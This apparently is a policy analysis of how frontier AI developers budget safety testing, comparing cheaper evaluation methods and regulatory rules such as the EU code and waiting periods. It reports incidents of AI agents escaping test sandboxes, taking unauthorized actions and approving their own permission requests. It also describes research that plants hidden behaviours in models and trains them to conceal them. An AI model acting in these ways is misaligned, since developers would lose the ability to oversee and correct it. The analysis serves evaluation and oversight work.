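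No customers were waiting for Model 2, so competition for customers can't explain why Anthropic tested it less, but competition in research might. A model that writes code and produces training data helps its developer build the next model sooner, so a month of testing before internal use delays that next model even when no launch depends on the testing.

### What developers gave up by waiting

Against this record stand several delays in 2026 that cost the companies something:

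| What the developer held back | How long | What came before it | Known or likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of a Mythos-level model, from April | Nine weeks | Tests showing unusual hacking ability | Sales to ordinary customers |
| Anthropic: changes to training environments, April | About a month | A backlog of flawed environments | Staff time and new training tasks |
| OpenAI: some frontier training, summer | Two weeks, longer for the largest runs | The Hugging Face break-in | "Great cost", with no figure |
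| OpenAI: development of Astra, from August | Until safeguards were ready | Tests that could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability | Slower development, possibly a later release |
| Anthropic: some evaluations and high-risk training, summer | Several weeks for the training, less for internal tests | Its own incidents with real systems | No figure |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, from November | At least six weeks | No incident, according to its chief executive | Part of its lead over rivals |

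The restricted release of Mythos Preview may have caused the most expensive delay. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not offer ordinary customers a model at that level until 9 June, when it launched Fable 5, which passes certain risky requests to a weaker model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). At the illustrative rate of $65 million per week, the nine-week delay would have cost $585 million. The true figure was probably lower, because the rate is based on third-quarter revenue and Anthropic's revenue was smaller in spring.

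Anthropic waited because of its test results, before outsiders suffered any known harm. This is strong evidence that competition does not always force a release. But Anthropic described the model as a striking leap over its previous best, and a developer that thinks it is well ahead of its competitors loses less by waiting, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race.

OpenAI's pause followed a break-in. Forlini reports that it was the first time the company had stopped parts of its AI development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it wrote in its September account that it had paused the training after the break-in to harden its infrastructure. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, excluding engineers' time and the idle or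 diverted training.

The delay to Astra is a more mixed case. Axios reported that OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow down after the test results, so a rule written before the summer delayed a valuable product. But in the three weeks before the announcement, agents in OpenAI's tests had escaped their environments at least three times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have applied its rule as strictly without those escapes.

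Anthropic's summer training pauses also came after Claude had already taken unauthorized actions. The company told Axios that it wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Most of the affected training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review.

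In early April, before the incidents, Anthropic had begun a less noticed shift away from product work and training. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and stopped work on most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. At the $500,000 a year per employee assumed earlier, three months of 150 engineers' time is worth about $19 million, and the postponed features may have been worth more.

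These decisions also helped the companies' reputations ahead of their planned share sales. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) describes them as competing to appear the more attentive to safety without losing customers to a stronger model. Competition can therefore encourage companies to pause visibly while discouraging them from spending an extra week on tests that outsiders won't hear about. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

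Anthropic's latest delay is the hardest to reconcile with a race. Amodei (2026) said on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused the delay.

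Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over a rival. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would slow development only if the whole industry did, and the delay goes further than that. Anthropic loses much less if it uses the chips in the meantime to serve customers or run other experiments than if they stand idle. Because Anthropic had not published a start date for the training, outsiders cannot verify that the delay is six weeks.

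### Telling the causes apart

Testing can get shorter for reasons unrelated to competition. Automated tests may find in a day what people used to find in a week. A new model may differ little from one the developer has already tested. The company may not have enough qualified staff. The testing-time formula shows why nobody can identify the cause from the number of weeks alone.

Competition raises *c*, the cost of a week of testing. A small change from the previous model lowers *p*, the chance of a new danger. Automation raises *k*, because each week of testing finds more, and a staff shortage lowers it. The developer without a rival had *p* = 0.2, *k* = 0.5, *L* = $500 million and *c* = $10 million, and tested for 3.2 weeks. Each of the following changes makes 1.8 weeks the cheapest choice:

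| What changes | Weeks of testing | Chance of an undetected danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.2 | 4% |
| Competition doubles the cost of a week, to $20 million | 1.8 | 8% |
| The new model is half as likely to have a new danger (*p* = 0.1) | 1.8 | 4% |
| Automation triples the effectiveness of testing (*k* = 1.5) | 1.8 | 1.3% |
| A staff shortage cuts it to a quarter (*k* = 0.125) | 1.8 | 16% |

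The last column is *c*/(*k*·*L*), the chance of danger that remains at the cheapest testing time. A developer that tests for less time because of automation can end up with a safer model, while the same reduction because of a staff shortage leaves four times the original chance of danger.

For o3, OpenAI in effect argued that *k* had risen, while the Financial Times's sources thought that *c* had. Both may be right. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with rivals, which is the most direct evidence that competition shortened tests, and the missing fine-tuning tests make their account more believable. But the sources were anonymous, and no published figures show how much automation had sped up the work.

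Competition can also affect testing through the other causes. If a company releases six models a year because its rivals do, each model will differ less from the last. If the same team tests all six, each gets a sixth of the time a single yearly model would have had, even if no one decided to cut testing. OpenAI may have had a staffing problem as well. Axios reported that by August 2026, Heidecke and several other people who had led safety work there had recently left. But departures of leaders are weak evidence of how many testers remain.

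For Anthropic, the evidence points mainly to a shortage of reviewers, since the company says environments arrived faster than its systems and staff could vet them. Competition may be why it kept producing them at that speed, but the company doesn't say so. The flaws in the 24-hour review came at least as much from weak methods as from lack of time.

The delays also fit the formula, because alarming test results and break-ins raise *p*. If that explanation is right, competition does the most harm in ordinary launches, when nobody has yet seen anything alarming and a few more days of testing seem wasteful. The six-week delay to pretraining is a partial exception, although it followed a summer in which every leading developer had reason to worry.

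Developers could settle much of this by publishing, for each release, when they set the launch date, when each test began and ended, and whether they postponed the launch because a test was unfinished. Competitive pressure to avoid delay is the likely reason for short tests if they regularly get shorter after a rival announces a model, but probably not if they are just as short when no rival is close to launching. Staff hours spent on each model, and the number of flagged environments or transcripts still awaiting human review, would show whether the company is short of reviewers.

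Checking the claim about automation requires an experiment, such as planting known faults in a model and comparing how many the developer's automated tests and its slower human studies each find. To support the claim that two snapshots are nearly identical, the developer could publish both snapshots' results on tests where neither gets close to a perfect score.

Some of these facts would be useful to competitors, but an evaluator inside the company can confirm them without publishing them. METR's staff in Anthropic's offices, for instance, could check whether the company had planned to start pretraining its next model in November.

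## Whether checking can be made cheaper without missing dangers

Testers can cut the cost of a check by running fewer tasks, stopping sooner, having a model do the work, replacing tests with proofs or reusing someone else's results. Most of these methods save a lot when the aim is to measure a model's average performance. But a dangerous fault can be so rare that it hardly changes the average, so a cheaper test may miss it.

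### Smaller tests

HELM, a collection of question-and-answer tests that Stanford researchers released in 2022, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. Research showed that 100 to 200 times less computing would rank the models in nearly the same order. That research led to Flash-HELM, a cheaper procedure described by Hugging Face, which gives every model a rough test and then examines only the best ones in detail. Another method, tinyBenchmarks, cuts MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, from 14,000 questions to 100 and estimates the full score with an error of about 2%. It uses earlier models' results to group questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, then keeps a representative question from each group and weights the answers to produce the estimate.

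A question that adds little to an estimate of the overall score may still reveal a danger. If a model gives harmful answers to 14 of the 14,000 questions, a random selection of 100 would include at least one of those 14 less than 10% of the time. Flash-HELM also tests the lowest-ranked models least, although a model that is mediocre overall can still contain dangerous knowledge about pathogens.

Shortening agent tests saves much less money. The best method that Hugging Face found keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents completed, and it cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Each remaining task is as expensive as before, since it may take an agent hundreds of steps. Dropping most of the tasks also makes the score noisy, because the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The 30% to 70% filter also removes the tasks that almost no earlier agent could do, which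 are the most likely to show that a new model has become dangerous.

In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) compared fourteen ways to choose test tasks without any results from earlier agents. Across ten benchmarks, they found that the best method depends on what the tester wants to know. To estimate an agent's success rate, it usually helps to pick a varied set of tasks. One method sorts tasks into categories by features such as length and type, then takes one from each category in turn. Using it to test GPT-5.2 Codex on 100 of 500 software tasks cost $47 instead of $225, and the estimated success rate was off by only 0.8 percentage points. But on a set of programming-contest problems, the method's typical error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for choosing tasks at random.

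Asking another model which tasks look hardest and running those finds more failures than choosing tasks at random. The best version of this method found 53 of GPT-5.2 Codex's failures in 100 tasks, while random choice found about 27. But the selected tasks understate the agent's success rate, which was 47% on those 100 tasks and 73% on all 500. The agent failed 136 of the 500 tasks, so even the best version missed 83 failures.

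A developer therefore can't rely on one small test for both purposes. In this study, "failure" means only that the agent didn't finish the task. Asgari and colleagues didn't test whether a model can predict which tasks will lead another model to misbehave, and that may be harder than predicting which tasks are difficult.

Testers can also save money by dropping weak candidates early. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) studied successive halving, in which testers run every agent on a small budget, discard the worse half and spend more on the rest. On a software benchmark, this usually found an agent statistically indistinguishable from the best, at 6.6% of the cost of testing every agent fully. The result assumes that testers know in advance what each task will cost. Matching the best agent in this sense is also a modest standard, because the benchmarks were often too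 small to separate the agents. In 27 of 35 cases where a more expensive agent scored higher than a cheaper one, the difference could have been luck.

Safety testers could use successive halving to find the scaffold that gets the best performance from a model. They would need to avoid discarding a scaffold that starts slowly, since AISI found that models solved some hacking tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens.

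The crudest way to save money is to cap spending on each attempt. In *Beyond Success Rate*, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76% of a set of hacking challenges with a cap of $0.80 and 86% with a cap of $2.10. A test can also cost little because the model refused to take part, in which case its ability wasn't measured. Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 attempts at the same challenges and scored 0%, at a total cost of $1.64.

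### Stopping when the answer is clear

Testers usually decide beforehand how many times to repeat each task, so they may keep repeating an easy one long after the result is obvious. In August 2026, AISI released optstop, a free tool that determines during a test when to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains how it works.

Suppose a test has 200 tasks and the tester plans to run each one ten times, or 2,000 runs in total. As results arrive, optstop calculates credible intervals, ranges that should contain the true success rate with a chosen probability, 97% by default. It calculates them for each task, using the repetitions so far, to determine whether to repeat that task again. It also calculates them for the whole group of tasks, using the combined results, to determine whether to continue with the group at all.

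It stops when either of two rules is met:

- The interval is narrower than a target set by the tester. A target of 5 percentage points means knowing the success rate to within about 2.5 points either way.
- The interval has almost stopped getting narrower, so more runs would add little.

If neither happens, the test runs to its planned end.

When a model fails a hundred times in a row, the interval for its success rate is narrow and close to zero, so a simple stopping rule might end the test just before the model's first success. To guard against this, Optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target whenever the estimated success rate is below 1%. With a 5-point target, the actual interval then has to be narrower than 1 point before the test can stop.

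Pilditch tried optstop on three public sets of questions, MATH, GPQA Diamond and MMLU, and on WritingBench, which scores pieces of writing. All nine experiments ran to the end while optstop recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the runs, and 81% on average. On a scale of 0 to 100, the score at that point differed from the final one by 0.6 points on average and by at most 2.2.

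These savings probably don't carry over to rare dangers. They came from a plan that ran each of about 200 tasks ten times, and a tester who can do only five long hacking runs has much less to cut. In experiments with pass-or-fail scoring, which is common in hacking tests, optstop saved 59% to 84%, less than with finely graded scores. The lowest success rate in any experiment was about 5%, so the safeguard for rates below 1% was never used.

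Pilditch tested the safeguard only on simulated data. In one simulation, a model succeeded in 0.65% of runs. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 runs and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With it, the tool continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. But for this simulation, Pilditch had set the safeguard to apply to estimates below 10% instead of the usual 1%. The 2.7% estimate is above the usual cut-off, so with the standard settings the test might still have stopped after 120 runs. Stopping there would have made the model look more capable than it was, which is a safer error than making it look less capable.

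The worse case is a model that hasn't succeeded yet. A simple calculation, which ignores how optstop combines tasks, shows the safeguard's limits. After *n* failures and no successes, a 97% interval reaches up to about 3.5/*n*, so it becomes narrower than 1 percentage point after roughly 350 runs. That is enough to rule out a success rate above 1%, but by the rule of three, ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 still takes 30,000 runs without a success. A tester can set a stricter target, but that removes most of the saving.

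Early stopping saves more testing when the danger is real. If one success would settle the question, testers can stop at the first one, which takes 20 attempts on average for a model that succeeds 5% of the time. No stopping rule lets testers show that a danger is absent with as little testing.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends trying the tool on completed tests first, then running it alongside a full test, and only then letting it stop one. This is sensible, especially because the intervals can be too narrow. In another of Pilditch's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

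### Models that test other models

Automation can save experts' time, which is often scarcer than computing power. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 before its release in 2025, it used auditing agents, which are models that look for deception and hidden goals in other models. Petri, a tool from the same year, uses a model to invent situations, play the user and imitate tool results. Another tool, Bloom, examines one kind of misbehaviour in depth.

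To measure what such an auditor misses, researchers need to know which behaviours a model is hiding. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, in copies of the open model Llama 3.3. They combined two ways of training in each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit to it, which gave 56 models. An automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

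One of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of the investigations that used only ordinary conversation. The most useful extra tool, which had another model write many different openings for the target to continue, raised the figure to 58%. Tools for examining the target's internals helped in some cases but did worse overall.

The result depended heavily on how the target had learned its behaviour. The success rate with the best tool was 83% to 87% when the target had learned from documents describing the behaviour. The tool helped little or not at all when the target had learned from examples and had also had the stronger training against confessing. A model that learns a bad behaviour because training rewarded it is probably more like these harder cases, so 58% may be too high an estimate for real faults.

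Other features of the experiment also made the investigator's job easier. It was told that every model was hiding something, and there was no penalty for wrong guesses. In a real audit, a person has to look into each false alarm, and Anthropic's staff have already fallen behind on warnings about the company's training environments. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model that wrote only 25,000 tokens per investigation. The stronger models available now would probably find more, especially if they could use more tokens.

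Repeated audits can miss the same behaviours each time. The investigator found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. More attempts of the same kind would mostly find the easy behaviours again, rather than the 89% of hidden behaviours that five investigations would find if each had an independent 35.5% chance of success.

A different method can help. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator records of Petri's conversations, it found the deferring habit in 41 of 64 attempts, but the concern for animal welfare in only 37. The investigator's overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. Petri had generated the conversations from a standard list of instructions, largely about opportunities for sabotage. A model can write thousands of tests from such a list without covering a danger that the list omits.

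Combining auditors works best if they miss different things. Suppose two auditors each miss 42% of hidden behaviours. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 18% of the behaviours will get past both, but if they always miss the same ones, the second auditor adds nothing. Butler and Finelli's objection to multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs applies here too. It may apply more strongly, because a developer often audits a new model with an older one trained on much the same data, and both models may treat the same bad behaviour as normal.

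One such blind spot comes from the auditor's own safety training. *ANCHOR* (2026) concerns audits in which a model plays a malicious user who wants to cause a catastrophe. Existing auditors either refuse the role or fail to get the target to do anything harmful, so the target looks safer than it is. None of these studies measures how often an auditor misses a fault because it has the same fault. Researchers could find out by planting one behaviour in both the auditor and the target and measuring how much less often the auditor then reports it.

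Automatic grading saves money too, but it can misgrade many results. On PaperBench, a test in which agents replicate AI research, Hugging Face puts the cost of grading one paper at $66 with OpenAI's o3-mini and about $830 with the larger o1. The cheaper grader is worth using only if it gives nearly the same marks, which testers can check by having an expert mark a sample. Scoring rules that don't use a model also need checking. Under the original rules of the customer-service test τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

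### Proof instead of testing

A mathematical proof can show that a program does what its specification requires for every possible input, which no number of test runs can do. For a long time, such proofs were too expensive for almost everyone. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls what all other programs may do. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that proving its 8,700 lines of code correct took 20 person-years, or half a day of work per line. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, counts about 25 person-years, including design and programming. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives a lower figure of about 12 person-years for the engineering, or $350 per line. The 25 person-years include a lot of research and new tools that a later project could reuse.

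Changing a proved program also took a lot of work. When the team added one feature to seL4, repairing the proofs took about a person-year, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). A study of seL4 and other large projects suggests that proof length grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved, so a specification twice as long needs a proof about four times as long.

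AI has since made proofs far cheaper to write. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 prove that the solutions to 1,007 programming-contest problems were correct. It proved all 1,325 necessary theorems in about 35 hours for $1,792. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. When a cheaper model tried each theorem first and Opus handled only the ones it couldn't prove, the recorded cost fell to $643. Lean, the proof language, uses a small, trusted component to check every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

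Checking large proofs has become faster too. OpenAI took 17 hours to verify its 166-page solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in Lean. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours. The estimate starts from an old rule of thumb, 40 hours per textbook page, and assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. Comparing hours exaggerates the saving in money, because many AI agents may have been working during those 17 hours. A reader of Cook's post estimated that the computing cost $1 million to $2 million.

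The researchers sell the verifier they were testing, and the contest programs are much easier to verify than a kernel. The programs are short and don't interact with one another, and the benchmark supplied a specification for each. If the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the specification, the price of $1.20 is weak evidence of what it would cost to verify something as large as seL4.

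A proof also covers only what its specification states. In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote a file-compression program called lean-zip and proved that compressing any file smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author had Claude attack the program with more than 105 million automatically generated inputs. Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found a serious one in the underlying Lean software, which every Lean proof assumes is correct. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash the part of lean-zip that opens archives, which the agents had not proved anything about.

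Writing a good specification is harder for AI than writing the program. In tests by the benchmark's creators, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a working program for the contest problems at the first attempt 92% of the time, but an acceptable specification only 48% of the time. People also have to check that a formal statement means what its author intended. *EconCSLib* (2026) presents almost a million lines of Lean, mostly written by AI, that formalise 24 economics papers in full or in part. Lean had accepted the proofs, but people had done little of the expensive work of comparing the formal statements with the papers. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that although AI has made proofs cheaper to produce, it has not by itself reduced the cost of establishing that they can be trusted.

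Most questions about a model's safety have no such specification. Nobody knows how to state "this model will not help a novice make a dangerous virus" as precisely as "decompressing a compressed file returns the original," because that would require defining help in terms of the billions of numbers that make up the model. Whether the model helps also depends on what the novice already knows and can do in a laboratory. Proofs can't replace an uplift trial, however cheap they become, until someone can specify precisely what the trial measures.

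Proofs could be more useful for the software around a model. A developer can state precisely that a program in a sandbox must never read a file outside it, or that an agent must never approve its own request for permission. Anthropic's models have broken both rules. Proving that the software enforces them would make tests less dangerous to run, although, as with lean-zip, the proof would still depend on the underlying hardware and software working correctly.

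### Sharing results

Several organisations often pay for the same test. A developer runs it before release, a university repeats part of it, an auditor runs it again and a journalist may check the result. If four organisations each spend $9,500 running PaperBench on the same model, they spend $38,000 in total and may learn little more than the first one did. Most organisations publish only a final score, which the next tester can't build on.

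Hugging Face promotes a common format for detailed results, called Every Eval Ever, with software that converts records from widely used testing tools. Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking tests combined. That seems too strong for agent tests, since using a result twice halves the cost per use, and the best method for selecting tasks saves at least as much. For tests where the agent must train a model, nobody has a general way to use fewer tasks, so sharing results is more promising.

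Two of the studies described above relied on shared records. Asgari and colleagues compared fourteen selection methods using published results, without running any agents. Srinivasan and Menzies drew on 58,197 records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The detail in those records also let them correct the leaderboard's cost for one set of runs from $489 to $42. The published figure had not properly accounted for text that the model could reuse at a discount. Some published prices for agent tests may therefore be much too high.

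Sharing results is less suitable for the most dangerous tests. A full record of a model planning a biological attack could help an attacker, and later models might learn a test's answers from published records. Each result also applies only to the model version, scaffold and token budget used in the test. An outside evaluator that reuses a developer's results saves money but no longer provides a second opinion. It could reuse the routine results and spend its own budget on the tests where a mistake would matter most.

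### Where the savings go

A developer that makes its tests cheaper or faster can run more of them or release its model sooner. AISI hopes testers will use the tool optstop to shift computing power to questions that are still uncertain. In the average experiment, the tool would have saved about 1,620 of 2,000 runs. If testers used all the saved runs to look for one rare kind of misbehaviour and saw none, they could rule out a rate above about 1 in 540.

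de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, stresses speed instead. De Moura, the chief architect of Lean, gives the example of a company that spends months testing software for new chips. If AI could write the software and prove it correct in one pass, the company would need only hours.

The testing-time formula suggests that the answer depends on what gets cheaper. Take the same two developers as before, one without a close rival, which loses $8 million for each week of delay, and one with a rival, which loses $38 million. Both also pay $2 million a week for the tests themselves. The table gives the cheapest testing time for each and the chance of an undetected danger that remains:

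| What changes | No close rival | Close rival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.2 weeks, 4% | 0.4 weeks, 16% |
| Tests cost half as much to run | 3.4 weeks, 3.6% | 0.5 weeks, 15.6% |
| Tests find dangers twice as fast | 2.3 weeks, 2% | 0.9 weeks, 8% |
| Twice as fast, but blind to one danger in ten | 2.2 weeks, 4% | 0.8 weeks, 10% |

Making each test run cheaper makes little difference, because most of the cost of testing comes from delaying release. Faster tests halve the remaining danger for both the developer with a rival and the one without. The developer without a rival also releases almost a week earlier, while the one with a rival tests for longer than before, because a week of testing now finds enough to justify the delay.

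The last row covers the case where the old tests could eventually find any danger, but the new ones miss a tenth of dangers however long they run. The developer without a rival then saves a week of testing, but the public is no safer than before. If the new tests missed more than a tenth, the public would be worse off, even though the developer's decision was reasonable and its test results looked just as good.

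No published figures show what developers do with such savings. OpenAI defended its shorter testing of o3 partly by pointing to automation, which suggests at least some of the gain went into speed. Optstop already records every decision to stop and the reason for it. A developer that uses it could publish how many runs it saved on each model, what it ran instead and whether it moved the release date.

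## Whether shared rules can protect developers who check thoroughly

If every leading developer has to test a model for four weeks, none of them loses customers to a rival that stopped after four days. In the earlier testing example, a week of testing cost $10 million for the developer without a close rival and $40 million for the developer with one. If all of the extra $30 million is business lost to the rival, a rule that delays both companies equally removes that loss. The cheapest testing time for the developer with a close rival then rises from three days back to 3.2 weeks.

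That is still six weeks short of the 9.2 weeks that would be best for society, because the developer continues to ignore other people's losses. So besides treating rivals equally, a shared rule has to require a certain amount of checking or make developers pay when they miss something.

### What European and Californian law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their most advanced models, which it presumes include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Act is vague about what assessing and reducing these risks involves in practice. A code of practice supplies the detail. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* stresses that signing the code is voluntary, but doing so gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

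The final text, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), covers most of the resources that testers run short of. A developer that signs must give its evaluation teams:

- time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, for which "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks"
- a computing budget large enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats
- adequate staff, with engineering support to find bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is
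- adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards

The 20 days are an example of a suitable period, not a fixed minimum, and the code gives no figures for computing or staff. But it does require developers to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, so a developer worried about well-funded hackers would find it hard to defend a small token budget.

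Independent outsiders must also test the model, with adequate time and resources of their own. A developer can skip this if it searches early for qualified evaluators and finds none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To show this, it must expect no materially different danger, know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk, and find that the new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't matter for safety. This exemption avoids a lot of repeated work, but quick benchmarks can't distinguish between two models that both score close to the maximum.

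Twenty business days of access would be an improvement on recent practice. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* found that GPT-5 apparently had the longest documented access period among recent models. METR received access on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August, and spent three weeks testing.

The labour is affordable. Ten people working for 20 business days would cost about $385,000 at the $500,000 a year assumed earlier. The code requires every signatory to consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A separate team for each would bring the total to about $1.5 million, excluding computing costs. If all the work took place after the model was otherwise ready, the four-week delay would cost $260 million at the illustrative $65 million a week, although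 the loss would be smaller if every rival had to wait too.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in Europe, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be about $2 billion. If skipping the four weeks saved a company $260 million, it would still lose money on average if the chance of such a fine were above 13%.

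California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires disclosure instead. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part. They must also report serious incidents and may not make false statements about catastrophic risk. But Qi (2026) points out in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* that the law doesn't require them to test the quality of their models. A company could comply by stating that it tests for three days and then doing so. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

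Disclosure may still protect careful developers a little. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it easier to restrain themselves when they can see what their rivals are doing, and published assessments make some of that visible.

Neither law does much about models that only the developer's staff use. The EU code requires a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market, and allows "lighter-touch" evaluations earlier in development. The summer's break-ins happened during that earlier stage.

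### A waiting period before internal use

*Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public releases without also delaying development and internal use. Under a rule that delayed only public releases, a developer could keep using its best model to build the next one while everyone else waited.

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) proposes a rule for the earlier stage. The developer would send an auditor a hash of each snapshot it wants to use. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights, and it changes if the weights do. For a set number of days afterward, staff could use the snapshot only for safety testing. Legislators might start with 10 days and raise the number to 90 as models develop faults that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together.

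The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any snapshot was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named snapshot early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

Training could continue during the wait. Wang considered blocking training too, but decided that this would give developers a reason to submit fewer snapshots for testing.

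A compulsory wait changes the developer's calculation because testing during it causes no further delay. Take the developer with a close rival again, which pays $2 million a week for the tests themselves and loses $38 million for each week of delay. Suppose that it has no other work to finish before it can use the model:

| Compulsory wait | Weeks of testing the developer chooses | Chance of an undetected danger |
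|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 16% |
| 10 days | 1.4 | 10% |
| 14 days | 2.0 | 7% |
| 60 days | 6.4 | 0.8% |
| 90 days | 6.4 | 0.8% |

Even a 10-day wait more than triples the testing time. But after 6.4 weeks of testing, another week costs the developer more than it expects to save, so with a longer wait the model sits idle for the remaining time. The rule would have to require testing as well as waiting to reach the 9.2 weeks of testing that society would want.

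Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both periods in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) In the forecast, the 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and the 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the last approved AI model, which is only slightly worse.

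Gould and Bostock count this against the proposal, since Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. But it is an advantage for someone who mainly wants better testing, because each new model would get two weeks of checks, compared with the 24 hours that Mythos Preview got, and overall progress would slow only modestly.

Qi argues that compulsory waits make released products more harmful. In Qi's model, two firms improve their products over time, and the first to release wins more of the market. If the law makes them wait after declaring a product finished, and they can't change it in the meantime, each declares it finished sooner. Firms that would have released after ten months stop work after eight if they face a two-month wait, so they release at the same time but with a worse product. In Qi's worked example, the harm a product does is proportional to e^(−2*γt*), where *t* is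 the development time and *γ* the speed of improvement. With *γ* at 0.2 a month, stopping two months early makes the harm 2.2 times as large.

This result assumes that nobody finds or fixes anything during the wait, but the purpose of Wang's rule is to allow time for both. Qi also assumes that a better model is safer, but one that is better at hacking may be more dangerous. The objection does identify a weakness in the rule, however. If testers find a fault on day nine and the developer retrains the model to remove it, the new version has a new hash and needs a new wait, so the developer has a reason to leave small faults unfixed. A shorter wait for repaired versions would weaken that incentive, if the auditor could confirm that the repair was the only change.

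### Rules about how developers use their chips

A government could also limit the share of computing that companies use to make models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how companies might report this share. A company would log every job on its chips, convert different chips to a common unit, and sort the jobs into categories. About every two weeks, it would publish the totals, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would check the disclosure.

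In one example, a company with no limit on the share of its computing that improves capabilities uses 66% this way, including 2% that serves customers but also produces training data. With pacing, which limits that share, it falls to 20%, and customers get 51%. Computing spent on safety evaluations would not count towards the limit, so a safety team would no longer compete with capability researchers for the same chips, although it would still compete with customers.

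Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that when a law applies only above a certain amount of computing or spending, a developer can avoid regulation by doing less safety work if that work counts towards the total. They also warn that vague accounting rules create loopholes.

Dean and Larsen describe several loopholes in their proposal. A company could do capability research on computers outside the audit or label it as something else. Executives could lie, or staff could hide work from them. Capability research is also hard to distinguish from other research. Dean and Larsen conclude that the basic audit isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown that companies have strong reasons to evade, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6%.

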